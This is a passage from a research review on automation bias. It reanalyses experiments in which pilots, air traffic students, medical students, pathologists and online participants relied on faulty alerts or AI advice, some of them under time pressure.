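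Comparing individuals gives some further evidence. Bailey found that operators who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation monitored worse overall. MITRE (2021) summarises a study that gives reason for caution about such findings. Forty students did the same three kinds of task as in the 1993 experiments, in two 40-minute sessions a day apart, and filled in a questionnaire on how prone they were to complacency about automation. Those with high scores were worse at monitoring, as expected, but they were also worse at tracking. If they had neglected the gauges because they trusted the automation, they should have had more attention left for tracking and done it at least as well as the others.

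The other questionnaires in that study suggest an alternative explanation. Complacency scores correlated at 0.596 with proneness to boredom and at 0.709 with a measure of everyday mental slips. The second correlation means that the scores for complacency and slips shared about half their variation. The complacency questionnaire may partly have picked out people whose minds wander, who would do badly at any task that demands steady attention.

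Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, avoided some of these differences between people by comparing each person with themselves. They had 204 students run a simulated air traffic control centre with automation that correctly handled 24 of 30 conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close. The students had to find and resolve the other six themselves. Every three minutes the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. The researchers used the ratings from the two pauses before each automation failure to predict how the student would handle it.

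Students resolved fewer of the conflicts that the automation had missed when they reported a higher workload than was usual for them, and more when they reported more trust than usual. The workload finding fits the lack-of-time view, and the trust finding is the opposite of what over-trust predicts. But in an earlier experiment, the same team found that slower responses followed increased trust, and that workload had no effect.

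Neither finding establishes causation, because Griffiths and colleagues measured workload and trust without changing either. Falling behind might have led a student both to report a heavy workload and to miss a conflict. A student who felt in control of the traffic might have rated the automation more favorably and also spotted its failures more quickly. The results do show that a rise in reported trust is not always a warning sign.

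### How load and trust work together

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, connects workload and trust through attention. It describes complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how a person divides attention, which depends on the person, the situation and the automation together. An operator with nothing else to do can watch a machine she trusts, but if she also has to steer, she must divide her attention and will probably give less to the task that seems to need it least. If nothing goes wrong while she looks away, or she doesn't notice when something does, she has a further reason to look away next time.

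This account explains why monitoring suffered in the 1993 simulation only when the automation's reliability was constant and people had other tasks to do. It also fits the review's finding that experts are susceptible as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not prevent the problem. Its weakness is that it fits too many results. If any combination of person, situation and machine can produce complacency, predicting which ones will requires a separate measure of trust and workload.

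Workload may also affect trust itself. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* proposes that busy operators stop tracking how well a system performs and rely on their earlier opinion of it. If so, someone who formed her opinion of a system during a good week would keep it through a busy week in which the system got worse. An experimenter would then find that she over-trusted the system, even though she missed its decline because she lacked time. This remains a conjecture, since the participants in that research had only one task, classifying vessels.

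For such a person, the two remedies would also affect each other. Giving her fewer tasks would give her time to check and, later, a more accurate view of what needs checking. Telling her the current error rate would correct her view at once, but it would soon be out of date again if she stayed as busy.

### From gauges to written drafts

These results apply only in part to reviewing a draft, because errors in a draft can be harder to notice than a abnormal gauge reading. A person can see at a glance that a needle is outside its normal range, but an error in a draft may look like any other sentence, and the reviewer may have to open another document to find it. Parasuraman and Riley say that monitoring is affected by how noticeable the relevant signals are, as well as by workload and the automation's reliability and consistency.

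Removing other tasks should therefore help less with reviewing drafts than it did in the 1993 simulation, where it brought detection close to its maximum. A reviewer with plenty of time can still miss a mistake because she lacks the knowledge to recognise it or does not think to check the right record. Difficulty can also make people rely on the machine even when they have enough time. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants who sorted shapes with automated help were more likely to seek that help, and were more influenced by it, when the task was hard.

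Timing differs as well. A fault on a gauge may last only a few seconds, so an operator who is steering at that moment misses it, but a mistake in a draft stays on the page until somebody approves the draft. A reviewer with other work can finish that first and come back, though reading carefully then keeps patients or colleagues waiting. The 1993 participants had to divide their attention from one second to the next, whereas a reviewer mostly decides how long to spend on one draft before she opens another.

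A reviewer also has to act before an error gets through. The operator of an automatic system can miss a failure by doing nothing, which is an omission error. A reviewer who approves a draft containing a false statement makes a commission error, but she has at least had the statement in front of her. The air traffic simulation falls between these cases. In one version, the automation only highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths, and the students had to work out which pairs would actually come too close. When the automation missed a conflict, these students resolved it faster than students whose automation resolved conflicts by itself, perhaps because they had been making such judgements all along.

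## Medical students prescribing with wrong alerts

Lyell and colleagues set no time limit in their prescribing experiment and, apart from a short interruption in some cases, gave the medical students nothing else to do. The students still made many errors because of wrong alerts, whereas in the flight simulations automation did no measurable harm to people whose only task was monitoring. The team published three analyses of the experiment. The 2017 paper reported the number of errors, and a 2018 paper compared the errors with the mental load that students reported. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used the system's records to see what students had looked up.

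### Nine cases for each student

The 120 students were in the last two years of medical degrees at Australian universities. Just over half rated their knowledge of medicines as fair, and only seven had any training in electronic prescribing. Each student worked through nine cases on a simulated prescribing system. Each case gave a short patient history and a list of medicines, one of which was unsafe for that patient. Students had to prescribe every medicine except the unsafe one. The system had a built-in drug reference with enough information to identify it.

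In three cases, the software correctly warned only about the unsafe medicine. In three others, it failed to flag the unsafe medicine and gave a false alert about a safe one, so a student could make both an omission error and a commission error. The last three cases had no alerts, and students knew this.

Each set of three cases had one simple case, one simple case with an interruption, and one complex case. Simple cases listed three medicines and three other facts, such as an allergy or a test result. Complex cases listed eight medicines and nine other facts. The interruption appeared once, while the student was viewing drug information. The student had to find three pieces of information, remember them and calculate a dose before continuing.

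The researchers told students that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect", and that they should always double-check with the reference. But half of the alerts were false by design, and the software missed half of the unsafe medicines it should have flagged.

A student who believed the description had much less reason to look up a medicine without an alert. Suppose she expected one unsafe medicine in every simple case, and took "highly accurate" to mean that the alerts catch nine out of ten unsafe medicines and are never false. Ten cases would contain 30 medicines, 10 of them unsafe. The alerts would flag nine, leaving one unsafe medicine among the other 21, or about 5%. If there were no alerts at all, she would expect a third of the medicines she checked to be unsafe. In fact, 25% of the medicines without an alert in these simple cases were unsafe.

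The instructions therefore encouraged over-trust, although they also told students to check. Because every student heard the same description, the experiment cannot show how much over-trust contributed to the errors.

### Errors with and without wrong alerts

The table gives the share of students who made each kind of error.

| Type of case | Prescribed the unsafe medicine, no alerts | Prescribed the unsafe medicine, wrong alerts | Left out the safe medicine, no alerts | Left out the safe medicine, wrong alerts |
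|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Wrong alerts raised omission errors by 33.3 percentage points in simple cases, 24.5 in interrupted cases and 26.7 in complex cases. They raised commission errors by 65.8, 53.5 and 51.7 points, respectively. These last three figures are differences from the cases without alerts, although the abstract of the 2017 paper reads as if they were the shares of students who made commission errors. Correct alerts helped a great deal, and with them fewer than one student in ten prescribed the unsafe medicine.

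Wrong alerts added fewer errors in the interrupted and complex cases than in the simple ones, the opposite of what we would expect if pressure made students depend more on the alerts. For omission errors, the interaction was about −9 points for interruptions and −7 for complexity. Lyell and colleagues concluded that neither interruptions nor complexity affected automation bias.

Their tests compared error rates between types of case but did not test the interaction. A rough calculation that treats each percentage as coming from a separate group of students gives a 95% range for the interaction of −26 to +9 points for interruptions and −23 to +10 for complexity. Pressure could therefore have made automation bias somewhat worse without the experiment detecting it, but an interaction of 15 points, as in the invented two-by-two example, is unlikely.

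The error rates were also too high for pressure to raise them much. In simple cases, students with wrong alerts already missed 79.2% of the unsafe medicines, so pressure could have added at most 21 percentage points.

### How much pressure there was

The interruption was mild because students returned to find their half-finished orders still on the screen and had plenty of time to remember what came next. Lyell and colleagues accept that more demanding competing tasks in a clinic might have had a different effect. The interruption may resemble a nurse's question during a ward round, but not the pressure of a waiting room that stays full all morning.

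The analysis also leaves out students who did not trigger the interruption, 36 of the 120 in the cases without alerts but only 4 in those with wrong alerts. The interruption appeared while a student was viewing drug information, so many of the 36 had probably not opened any. The interrupted group without alerts may therefore have lost some of its least careful members, and the 24.5-point difference compares groups that do not fully match. The significance test avoided this problem by using only the 82 students who triggered the interruption in both conditions.

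The 2018 analysis found that students reported the complex cases to be significantly more demanding. Without alerts, though, they missed the unsafe medicine about as often in complex cases as in simple ones. The 2017 paper suggests that the difference in complexity was too small to affect error rates, given that students missed nearly half of the unsafe medicines even in simple cases. Complexity did make them leave out more safe medicines when there were no alerts, perhaps because it is easier to forget one of eight medicines than one of three.

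Students could also take longer on complex cases, and their median time rose from 2 minutes 45 seconds for simple cases to 5 minutes 25 seconds for complex ones. That is almost twice as long, but the complex cases had nearly three times as many medicines, so the time per medicine fell from 55 seconds to 41.

Checking fell further. When students opened the drug reference, they spent 33.6% of their time in it on simple cases and 19.5% on complex ones. Multiplying these shares by the median times gives roughly 55 seconds of reading for the three medicines in a simple case and 63 seconds for the eight in a complex one, or about 18 and 8 seconds per medicine. These figures are estimates, because the medians include students who did not open the reference.

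Students seem to have spent about a minute reading each case, however much there was to check. The circuit-board inspectors described earlier behaved similarly, stopping after one or two scans whatever the defect rate. Yet the less thorough checking did not lead students to miss more unsafe medicines, which Lyell and colleagues call puzzling. One possible reason is that someone who knows what to look for can find it in eight seconds on the right page, but would not find it even in 18 seconds on the wrong one.

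### Students who missed errors reported less load

In the 2018 analysis, students who made omission errors reported significantly less mental load than those who did not. If overload had caused the errors, they should have reported more. Overload is a common explanation for medical error, and AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, cites studies that link cognitive overload to task errors and to default thinking in place of conscious analysis.

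This counts against one version of the overload explanation, in which a student works hard on a case but misses the interaction between two medicines because there are too many facts to keep in mind. Such a student would report a high load. Lyell and colleagues conclude instead that the students who missed errors put less mental effort into the task. They call these students "cognitive misers", a psychologists' term for people who prefer quick, adequate thinking to slower, more accurate thinking.

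But low load may be a result of not checking. One student might open the reference for all three medicines, compare each entry with the patient's history and find the problem, while another enters the three prescriptions and moves on. The first would do more mental work and rate the load higher. The second student's lower rating would reflect the skipped checks, but wouldn't show why she skipped them. She may have trusted the alerts, or she may have been tired after six cases and wanted to finish. Similarly, a doctor with forty drafts waiting might rate one as easy because she only glanced at it before approving it.

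Reported load therefore cannot rule out lack of time as a cause, since people who are short of time may skip checks to avoid effort. Load can explain the decision to check only if it comes before that decision. In the air traffic simulation described earlier, the workload ratings came before each automation failure, and higher workload went with worse results. This difference in timing may help explain why the two experiments point in opposite directions, although the tasks also differed.

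Commission errors complicate this explanation. Students who skipped the reference were much more likely to obey a false alert, so if skipping it lowers reported load, those who obeyed false alerts should also have reported less load. The 2018 analysis did not find this difference. An alert may take some effort even from a student who obeys it, because she has to read it and either remove the medicine or give a reason to keep it. When no alert appears, she can make an omission error without making any decision.

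The comparison between simple and complex cases is better evidence against overload than the students' ratings. Skipping checks could have lowered the ratings, but it could not have changed a case's complexity, which the researchers set. Students reported a higher load on complex cases but did not miss more unsafe medicines, with or without wrong alerts. This evidence covers only the range of difficulty in the experiment and people who could slow down when a case became harder.

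### What the students looked up

The system recorded which drug references each student opened and for how long. In their 2019 analysis, Lyell and colleagues used these records from the simple and complex cases. They left out the interrupted cases because the interruption came in the middle of checking. The table shows how often students opened the page on the unsafe medicine, and how often they then missed the error.

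| | Opened the page | Missed the error after opening it | Missed the error without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Right alerts | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Wrong alerts | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

With wrong alerts, students opened the relevant page a third as often as they did without alerts. Of their 185 omission errors, 168 came from students who had never opened the page. An error count alone could not have shown whether students needed a reason to look at the page or help recognising the problem once they did.

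Alerts also changed which medicines students checked, directing them mostly to the flagged ones. When an alert correctly flagged the unsafe medicine, 44.2% opened its page, almost as many as without alerts. When an alert wrongly flagged a safe medicine, 48.9% opened that medicine's page. Every case with a missing alert also had a false one, so it is unclear from the records whether students ignored the unsafe medicine because it had no alert or because the false alert distracted them. Cases with a missing alert and no false one would have answered this question. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two types of error.

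The time figures also suggest that students paid less attention to the reference when the alerts were wrong. Those who opened it spent 34% of their time in it without alerts and 26.6% with wrong alerts. This drop is much smaller than the two-thirds fall in how often they opened the relevant page.

### Did less checking cause the errors?

Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that reduced checking caused more errors. The researchers assigned the alerts, so we know the alerts caused page openings to fall from 47.1% to 15.4%. The effect of checking on errors is less certain, because students chose for themselves whether to open a page. A student who already suspected a medicine would be more likely both to look it up and to leave it out, even if the page told her nothing new. Careful students would also be more likely to do both. The difference in errors between students who opened the page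 and those who did not therefore probably overstates how much opening it helped.

Even taken at face value, less frequent opening explains only part of the harm. In these cases, wrong alerts raised omission errors from 47.1% to 77.1%, or 30 points. Suppose that students with wrong alerts had opened the page 47.1% of the time, and that those who opened it still missed 45.9% of errors and the rest 82.8%. The overall miss rate would then have been

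0.471 × 45.9% + 0.529 × 82.8% = 65.4%

This is about 12 points lower than the actual rate. Using the miss rates from the cases without alerts instead gives a difference of 7 points. How often students opened the page therefore leaves 18 to 23 of the 30 points unexplained.

Much of the remainder comes from students who did not open the page. These students caught 42.5% of the errors without alerts, presumably from memory, but only 17.2% with wrong alerts. They may have thought less about a medicine when no alert appeared. But the two groups also contain different people. Without alerts, many of those who skip the page may have already recognised the problem. Wrong alerts add students who needed to look the medicine up and would otherwise have done so. A record of pages opened cannot separate these two effects.

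Some students opened the right page and still made the error, the "looking but not seeing" described earlier. Among those who looked up a falsely flagged medicine, 45.9% followed the alert, although the page contradicted it and they had been told to believe the page. Omission errors of this kind also occurred without alerts, when 35.4% of those who opened the page missed the problem. The 45.9% with wrong alerts comes from only 37 cases, and the difference could be chance. Some of these failures may have had more to do with inexperience than with automation.

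In cases where students opened at least one page, they spent more of their time reading when they made no omission error (28.4%) than when they made one (24.7%). In a simple case of median length, that difference is about six seconds. Those seconds might matter if a student spent them on the sentence about the patient's allergy, but the records don't capture what she was reading or whether she understood it.

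### Unlimited time and nobody waiting

The experiment shows that automation bias can occur without time pressure. Students had no deadline, yet they spent under three minutes on a typical simple case, and when the alerts were wrong, most never opened the page that would have exposed the error. This fits the over-trust view, which predicts that reviewers will leave extra time unused.

By the earlier formula for checking time, a reviewer who knows the error rate would also leave time unused if she had little to lose from a mistake. The students had little to lose, since the patients were fictional and the reward for taking part was two film vouchers and a certificate. But the stakes were just as low in the cases without alerts, where students opened the relevant page three times as often. Something about the alerts must explain that difference, and one plausible explanation is that students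 believed the software had already done the checking. The published analyses report no estimates from the students of how often the alerts were wrong, so the experiment offers no direct evidence of what they believed.

Students also made errors unrelated to the planted ones, mostly slips in copying prescriptions. Lyell and colleagues counted 137 of these errors without alerts and 91 with wrong alerts, but did not test the difference. The alerts may have freed some attention for the rest of the task, so that students who looked up less copied more carefully. However, many of the slips were medicines left out of the order, and students without alerts may have withheld some of those out of caution.

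A doctor in a clinic has more to lose from a mistake than these students did, which should make her check longer, but having patients waiting should make her check less. The experiment included neither pressure, so readers cannot tell from its error rates which would matter more.

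## Pathologists estimating tumour cells against a timer

The medical students had no time limit, but 28 pathology experts in another experiment did half of their work against a countdown. They did all of it both with and without AI, in a two-by-two design. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) measured how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) used the same experiment to study cases where the expert and the AI made similar mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* then analysed how far the advice moved people's answers.

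The experts looked at images of stained tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Genetic tests need a minimum percentage of tumour cells, which is 25% for direct DNA sequencing. If a pathologist thinks a sample has enough tumour cells when it does not, the test may miss a mutation. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work. Pathologists therefore estimate by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

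### Ten seconds per image

Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in the same 20 images twice, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI. In the AI round, they saw the model's estimate and could switch on coloured dots showing which cells it had classified as tumour. In both rounds, ten of the images had a timer.

To set the limit, Rosbach and colleagues calculated that entering an answer takes at least about seven seconds. People who tested the experiment found this too short, so the team allowed ten seconds, the fastest tester's average time per image. Experts could still enter an answer after the countdown ended, but the page blurred the image and the AI's output after three quarters of the time, which left about seven and a half seconds to study the image, read the advice and compare it with the dots. Even an expert who distrusted the AI could hardly have checked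 its output properly in that time.

The timed and untimed images were comparable overall. The team divided the images into two sets of ten, matched for tumour content, staining problems and the direction of the AI's errors. They randomly assigned which set each expert started with and whether the timer was on, so each set was timed for some experts and untimed for others. The comparison between working alone and working with AI is weaker, because everyone used the AI second, after they had already seen the images.

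The table shows how far the experts' estimates were from the true percentage on average, in percentage points.

| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| With AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |

AI reduced the average error by 1.8 points without the timer and by 3.1 points with it. The overall benefit was statistically significant, but the difference between the two reductions was not (p = 0.46). These results don't suggest that the timer made AI harmful overall. But the averages combine good and bad advice, so large benefits on some images could hide harm on others.

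### When wrong advice overturns a correct estimate

The advice came from a working image-recognition model trained on one collection of breast cancer images. The researchers tested the model on images from three collections, one of them of bowel cancer. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. These errors were more realistic than planted ones would have been, but the researchers could not choose which images had them. An image that the model gets wrong may also be hard for a person, and no expert saw the same image with both right and wrong advice.

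The team measured automation bias by counting negative consultations, cases in which an expert's correct first estimate became wrong after wrong advice. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of the 25% threshold as the truth. Suppose that 40% of the cells are tumour cells. An expert working alone estimates 35%, which is correct because both figures are above 25%. Two weeks later the AI gives 15% and she answers 22%, which counts as a negative consultation. An answer of 26% would not have counted, although the AI's advice would still have moved her estimate 9 points in the wrong direction.

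Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 38 were negative consultations, or about 7%. Another 29 were positive consultations, in which right advice corrected a wrong first estimate. The 7% understates how often experts followed wrong advice when they received it, because the 560 include every image on which the advice was right. If the advice was wrong and the first estimate correct in 100 cases, for example, the experts would have given way in 38% of them. The 7% therefore cannot be compared with the medical students' miss rates of 75% and more, which come only from cases with wrong alerts.

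Some of the 38 cases may have had nothing to do with the AI. If an image contains 28% tumour cells, an expert who ignores the advice might say 30% one day and 22% two weeks later. If the AI said 20%, her second answer would count as a negative consultation. A group that did both rounds without the AI would have shown how often experts change their answers like this. Failing that, one could count how often the study's experts crossed the threshold in the opposite direction to the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* does not report that number, but other researchers could work it out from the anonymised answers in Rosbach's online repository.

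### The same frequency, but larger errors

Negative consultations were equally common with and without the timer, at 19 out of 280 in each case. But the timer seemed to make them more severe. In these cases, the final answers were on average 27.8 points from the truth with the timer and 19.4 points without it.

The table shows how severity can rise while frequency stays the same. In this example, the expert's first estimate is exactly right and the AI's figure is too low. She moves 48% of the way towards the AI's figure without the timer and 54% with it.

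| True percentage and first estimate | AI's figure | Answer without timer | Answer with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| 60% | 20% | 40.8% | 38.4% |

With or without the timer, her answer for the 40% sample is below the 25% threshold and her answer for the 60% sample is above it. One of her two answers is therefore a negative consultation in both conditions, but the timer increases the error in that answer from 16.8 to 18.9 points.

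Frequency would rise only if the AI's added influence under the timer pushed another answer past the threshold. With a true percentage of 30% and an AI figure of 20%, she would answer 25.2% without the timer and 24.6% with it, which adds a negative consultation. But the new case's error is only 5.4 points, so average severity with the timer would fall from 18.9 to about 12.2. Severity is averaged over only the cases that cross the threshold, so it can fall even when the advice influences every answer more.

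The actual counts are too small to settle either question. A rough calculation that treats the estimates as independent gives a 95% range of about 4 percentage points either way for the change in frequency, so the deadline could have raised the rate from 7% to 11% without the experiment detecting it. *Stuck on Suggestions* acknowledges that there may have been too few cases to show such an effect. For severity, a similar calculation gives a range from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 21, so the observed rise of 8.4 could be chance. The team did not test this rise because it had too few cases for its usual methods.

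The 19 timed cases may also involve different images from the 19 untimed ones. Matching the two sets of images made the conditions comparable overall, but it didn't ensure the same for the few cases in which somebody changed a correct answer to a wrong one. If more of the timed cases happened to involve images on which the AI was far off, severity would rise even if the deadline had no effect on how people used the advice.

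*Stuck on Suggestions* suggests that the errors grew because experts relied more on the AI when they were short of time, but reliance rose only from 48% to 54%, which is too little to explain the whole increase in errors. Even if the AI's figure was 100 points away from the expert's own, moving another 6% of the way would change her answer by only 6 points. Either reliance increased much more in these 19 cases than on average, or something else contributed.

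### Working out the weight of advice

The 48% and 54% are average weights of advice. In its simplest form, this measure is how far a person moves from her first estimate toward the advice, divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. If she first says 30%, the AI says 50% and she settles on 40%, the weight is 10/20 = 0.5. If she moves to 25% instead, away from the advice, the weight is −5/20 = −0.25.

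To keep every score between 0 and 1, the team used a variant:

|final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars remove the direction of each difference and keep only its size. When the final answer lies between the first estimate and the advice, the formula gives the same result as the simple version. But when the expert moves from 30% to 25%, away from the AI's 50%, it gives 5/(25 + 5) = 0.17, as though she had followed the advice a little.

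By this measure, the average weight rose from 0.48 without the timer to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The 95% range for the increase is about 0.01 to 0.11. In a separate calculation in the same paper of how much the first estimate and the advice each contributed to the final answer, the AI's estimated share was 0.41 without the timer and 0.48 with it.

The level of these scores is hard to interpret, because the first estimate was two weeks old. An expert who ignored the AI and judged each image afresh could still have an average weight of advice of 0.5. This would happen if her first estimate, her second estimate and the AI's figure all missed the truth by independent random amounts of about the same size, because her second estimate would then be as far from her first as from the AI's figure, on average. The AI would also seem to contribute in the separate calculation, because its figure contains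 information about the image that her first estimate lacks.

The experts probably did not ignore the AI, since their estimates improved when they had it. Frei, Oberson and colleagues found a larger improvement in *Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction* (2023), where 69 pathologists estimated the tumour cell fraction in ten images and then revised their estimates with AI. The typical spread of their estimates around the truth fell from 9.9 to 5.8 percentage points. But an average weight near 0.5 does not show that experts moved halfway towards the advice.

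The increase under the timer is better evidence. Hurried estimates vary more, which raises the score even if nobody uses the AI more. But when the experts worked alone, their errors were only 13% larger with the timer. In the example of the expert who ignores the AI, that would raise the score by only about 0.01. Most of the observed increase of 0.06 therefore has another explanation, most likely greater use of the advice.

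### Bias, or a good use of the advice?

A person who knows that her own estimate has become less reliable should give more weight to someone else's. If two estimates have independent errors and neither is systematically too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the AI a weight of

(own error)² / [(own error)² + (AI's error)²]

where each error is the typical size of a miss. When both are equally accurate, the weight is 0.5, which matches the benchmark for rational use of advice that *Stuck on Suggestions* cites. People who take advice in experiments usually move only about 30% of the way.

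A weight of 0.48 would be right for an expert whose typical error is 0.96 times the AI's, since 0.96²/(0.96² + 1) = 0.48. The timer raised the experts' own errors by 13%, which would bring that ratio to 1.08 and the best weight to 1.08²/(1.08² + 1) = 0.54. This is the average weight the team observed under the timer. The match is this close partly by luck, given how uncertain both the weights and the timer's effect are. But it means that the experts could have relied more on the AI under time pressure without trusting it any more than before.

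On this reading, a warning that made an expert distrust the AI would increase her average error, because she would rely more on her own hurried estimate, which is less accurate than the AI's. With more time, her own estimate would be more accurate and the advice would matter less. Even if she weights the advice well on average, it can still make her estimates worse on particular images, because an expert who cannot tell which advice is wrong will give some weight to all of it.

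The experts may have had some ability to tell when the AI was more accurate than they were. The AI's figure had a share of 0.74 in the final answer when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. But part of that difference would appear even if they ignored the AI, because a fresh estimate tends to be nearer to whichever earlier figure was more accurate.

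None of this rules out over-trust. Experts might have given the AI the right weight on average while overestimating its accuracy, and the experiment did not measure how accurate they thought it was. The countdown also differed from the pressure in a real laboratory, where, as *Stuck on Suggestions* points out, pathologists are short of time because they have many specimens to examine.

### When the expert and the AI are both wrong

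A negative consultation requires a correct first estimate, so the 7% excludes errors that the expert and the AI share. If an expert estimates 35%, the AI estimates 38% and the truth is 20%, the advice seems to confirm her answer, which researchers call false confirmation. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Rikard Rosenbacke in which doctors almost never revised a wrong diagnosis after an AI agreed with it. These cases made up two thirds of the errors in that study.

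To look for false confirmation among the pathologists, the team selected 216 cases in which the first estimate, the AI's figure and the final answer were all too high or all too low, and the final answer was off by more than 5 points. For every extra point between the AI's figure and the first estimate, the final answer was 0.61 points further from the AI's figure. The team read this as a sign that people accept wrong advice more readily when it resembles their own mistake, but recognised that someone who gives all advice the same weight would produce the same pattern. For example, an expert who always moves 39% of the way towards the AI's figure ends up 61% of the original distance from it.

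They therefore compared advice within 15 points of the first estimate with advice further away. The AI's share in the final answer was 0.60 for close advice and 0.43 for distant advice. False confirmation would produce this pattern, but the 0.60 comes from only 78 cases and has a standard error of 0.17, as large as the difference itself. The experts were also more confident when the advice was close, with an average rating of 3.87 out of 5, against 3.24 when it was distant. Agreement between two judges is normally a good reason for confidence, unless both have made the same mistake.

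The team expected time pressure to make false confirmation worse, but the 0.61 link was weaker with the timer (0.56) than without it (0.65). They suggest that automation bias may have replaced some of the confirmation bias. A simpler explanation is that the weaker link may be the same increase in the weight of advice, measured in another way. If people give the AI a constant weight, a link of 0.65 corresponds to a weight of 0.35, and a link of 0.56 to a weight of 0.44.

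To counter false confirmation, *AI and XAI second opinion* (2025) recommends that doctors decide for themselves before consulting the AI. This would expose disagreements that an expert might otherwise overlook. It does less for shared errors, because the pathologists had already made their own estimates in the first round, and they have no reason to look again when the AI agrees with them.

### Experience and confidence

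*Stuck on Suggestions* also examined which experts gave the AI more weight, grouping them by years of experience into four bands, from under 5 to over 15. The weight of advice was 0.06 lower with each step up in experience, as large a difference as the timer made. Experienced pathologists may have been right to rely less on the AI if their own estimates were better, but they may also have ignored good advice. Only two of the 28 experts had under 5 years' experience, so the results are weak evidence about beginners.

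Experts who were more confident when working alone gave the AI slightly less weight, about 0.03 less for each point on the five-point scale, a result of borderline statistical significance. The paper treats this confidence as a measure of self-efficacy (belief in one's own ability). During the AI round, each extra point of confidence was instead associated with a weight 0.08 higher. The experts rated their confidence after answering, so this does not show that confidence made them rely on the AI. They may have felt more confident because their answer was close to the AI's.

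## Time limits in online experiments, and what response times add

The pathologists' countdown left too little time to check the AI's figure, whatever they thought of it. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) used a milder clock to hurry people, but did not stop anyone who took longer. They ran two experiments on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

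Participants played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. For one alien, brain fog implied low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquillisers. Two medicines worked for each alien, but one treated more of the symptoms. Participants scored 1 for the better medicine, 0.5 for the other that worked and 0 for a wrong one. The screen showed everything they needed to check an answer.

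The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, the second-best in 20% and a wrong one in 20%, and gave a reason each time. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as how often a participant gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was second-best or wrong.

One group worked without AI. The "AI-before" group saw the AI's advice with the question. The "AI-after" group answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The "mixed" group was given one of these three arrangements at random for each alien.

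Participants under time pressure saw one timer for the whole shift and another that counted down a suggested 60 seconds per alien. The second timer turned red at zero and kept counting, but there was no penalty for going over. Participants without timers also had a fixed shift in which to treat as many aliens as possible, so they had some reason to hurry.

### People worked faster than the timer asked

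In the second experiment, 316 people worked one 20-minute shift each, either with timers or without.

| | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per alien, no timers | Seconds per alien, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI-before | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| AI-after | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
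| Mixed | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

The timers raised overreliance in the AI-before group by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). Overreliance differed significantly between the three forms of assistance only with timers, when the AI-before group accepted more faulty advice than the other two groups.

The gap between AI-before and AI-after grew from 5 points to 15, but this is only weak evidence that the time limit changed how the forms of assistance compare. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a 95% range of −7 to +27 points for that growth. In the first experiment, the forms differed in overreliance both with and without timers.

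The AI-before group spent an average of 41 seconds on each alien, although the timer suggested 60. Lack of time to check therefore cannot explain most of their errors the way it could for the pathologists. The timers seem instead to have given participants a reason to work faster, because time spent on one alien left less for others. At 41 seconds each, a participant could treat 29 aliens in a shift, compared with 16 at 76 seconds. Some people may also have hurried because the countdown made them nervous.

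### How many errors would people have made anyway?

The timers also lowered the score of people who worked without AI, from 0.66 to 0.51. Having the AI's advice from the start helped more under time pressure, raising scores on average by 0.23 with timers and 0.11 without them.

The no-AI group could also have shown how much of the 18-point rise in overreliance came from the advice. People working without the AI sometimes choose the same wrong medicine it would have recommended, and probably do so more often when hurried. Swaroop and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but the scores give a rough idea.

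If hurried people without AI lost all of their 0.15 points by choosing the second-best medicine instead of the best, which costs half a point, they must have done so in another 30% of cases. Half of the AI's faulty recommendations were for the second-best medicine, so agreement with faulty advice would have risen by 15 percentage points even if nobody had seen any. If they lost the points by choosing wrong medicines instead, spread evenly over three wrong options, agreement would have risen by only 2.5 percentage points. The advice itself may therefore account for as few as 3 or as many as 15 of the 18 percentage points. Comparing the no-AI group's answers with the advice they would have received would show how much it accounts for.

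Some participants may also have accepted faulty advice after checking it. The second-best medicine does work, so the AI's recommendation passes when a participant tests it against the rules. The participant has to check the other medicines too to discover that it is not the best. Stopping after one successful test is a natural way to save time and does not require much trust in the AI. The published overreliance figures combine these cases with those in which the recommended medicine was wrong.

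### After the timer disappears

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with timers in every other shift. Overreliance in the AI-before group was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a small difference that could be due to chance. It may be small partly because people who had worked with timers stayed fast when the timers were gone. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that these participants had learned a quick way of working and kept to it, even if it made them less accurate. Practice may also have made them faster.

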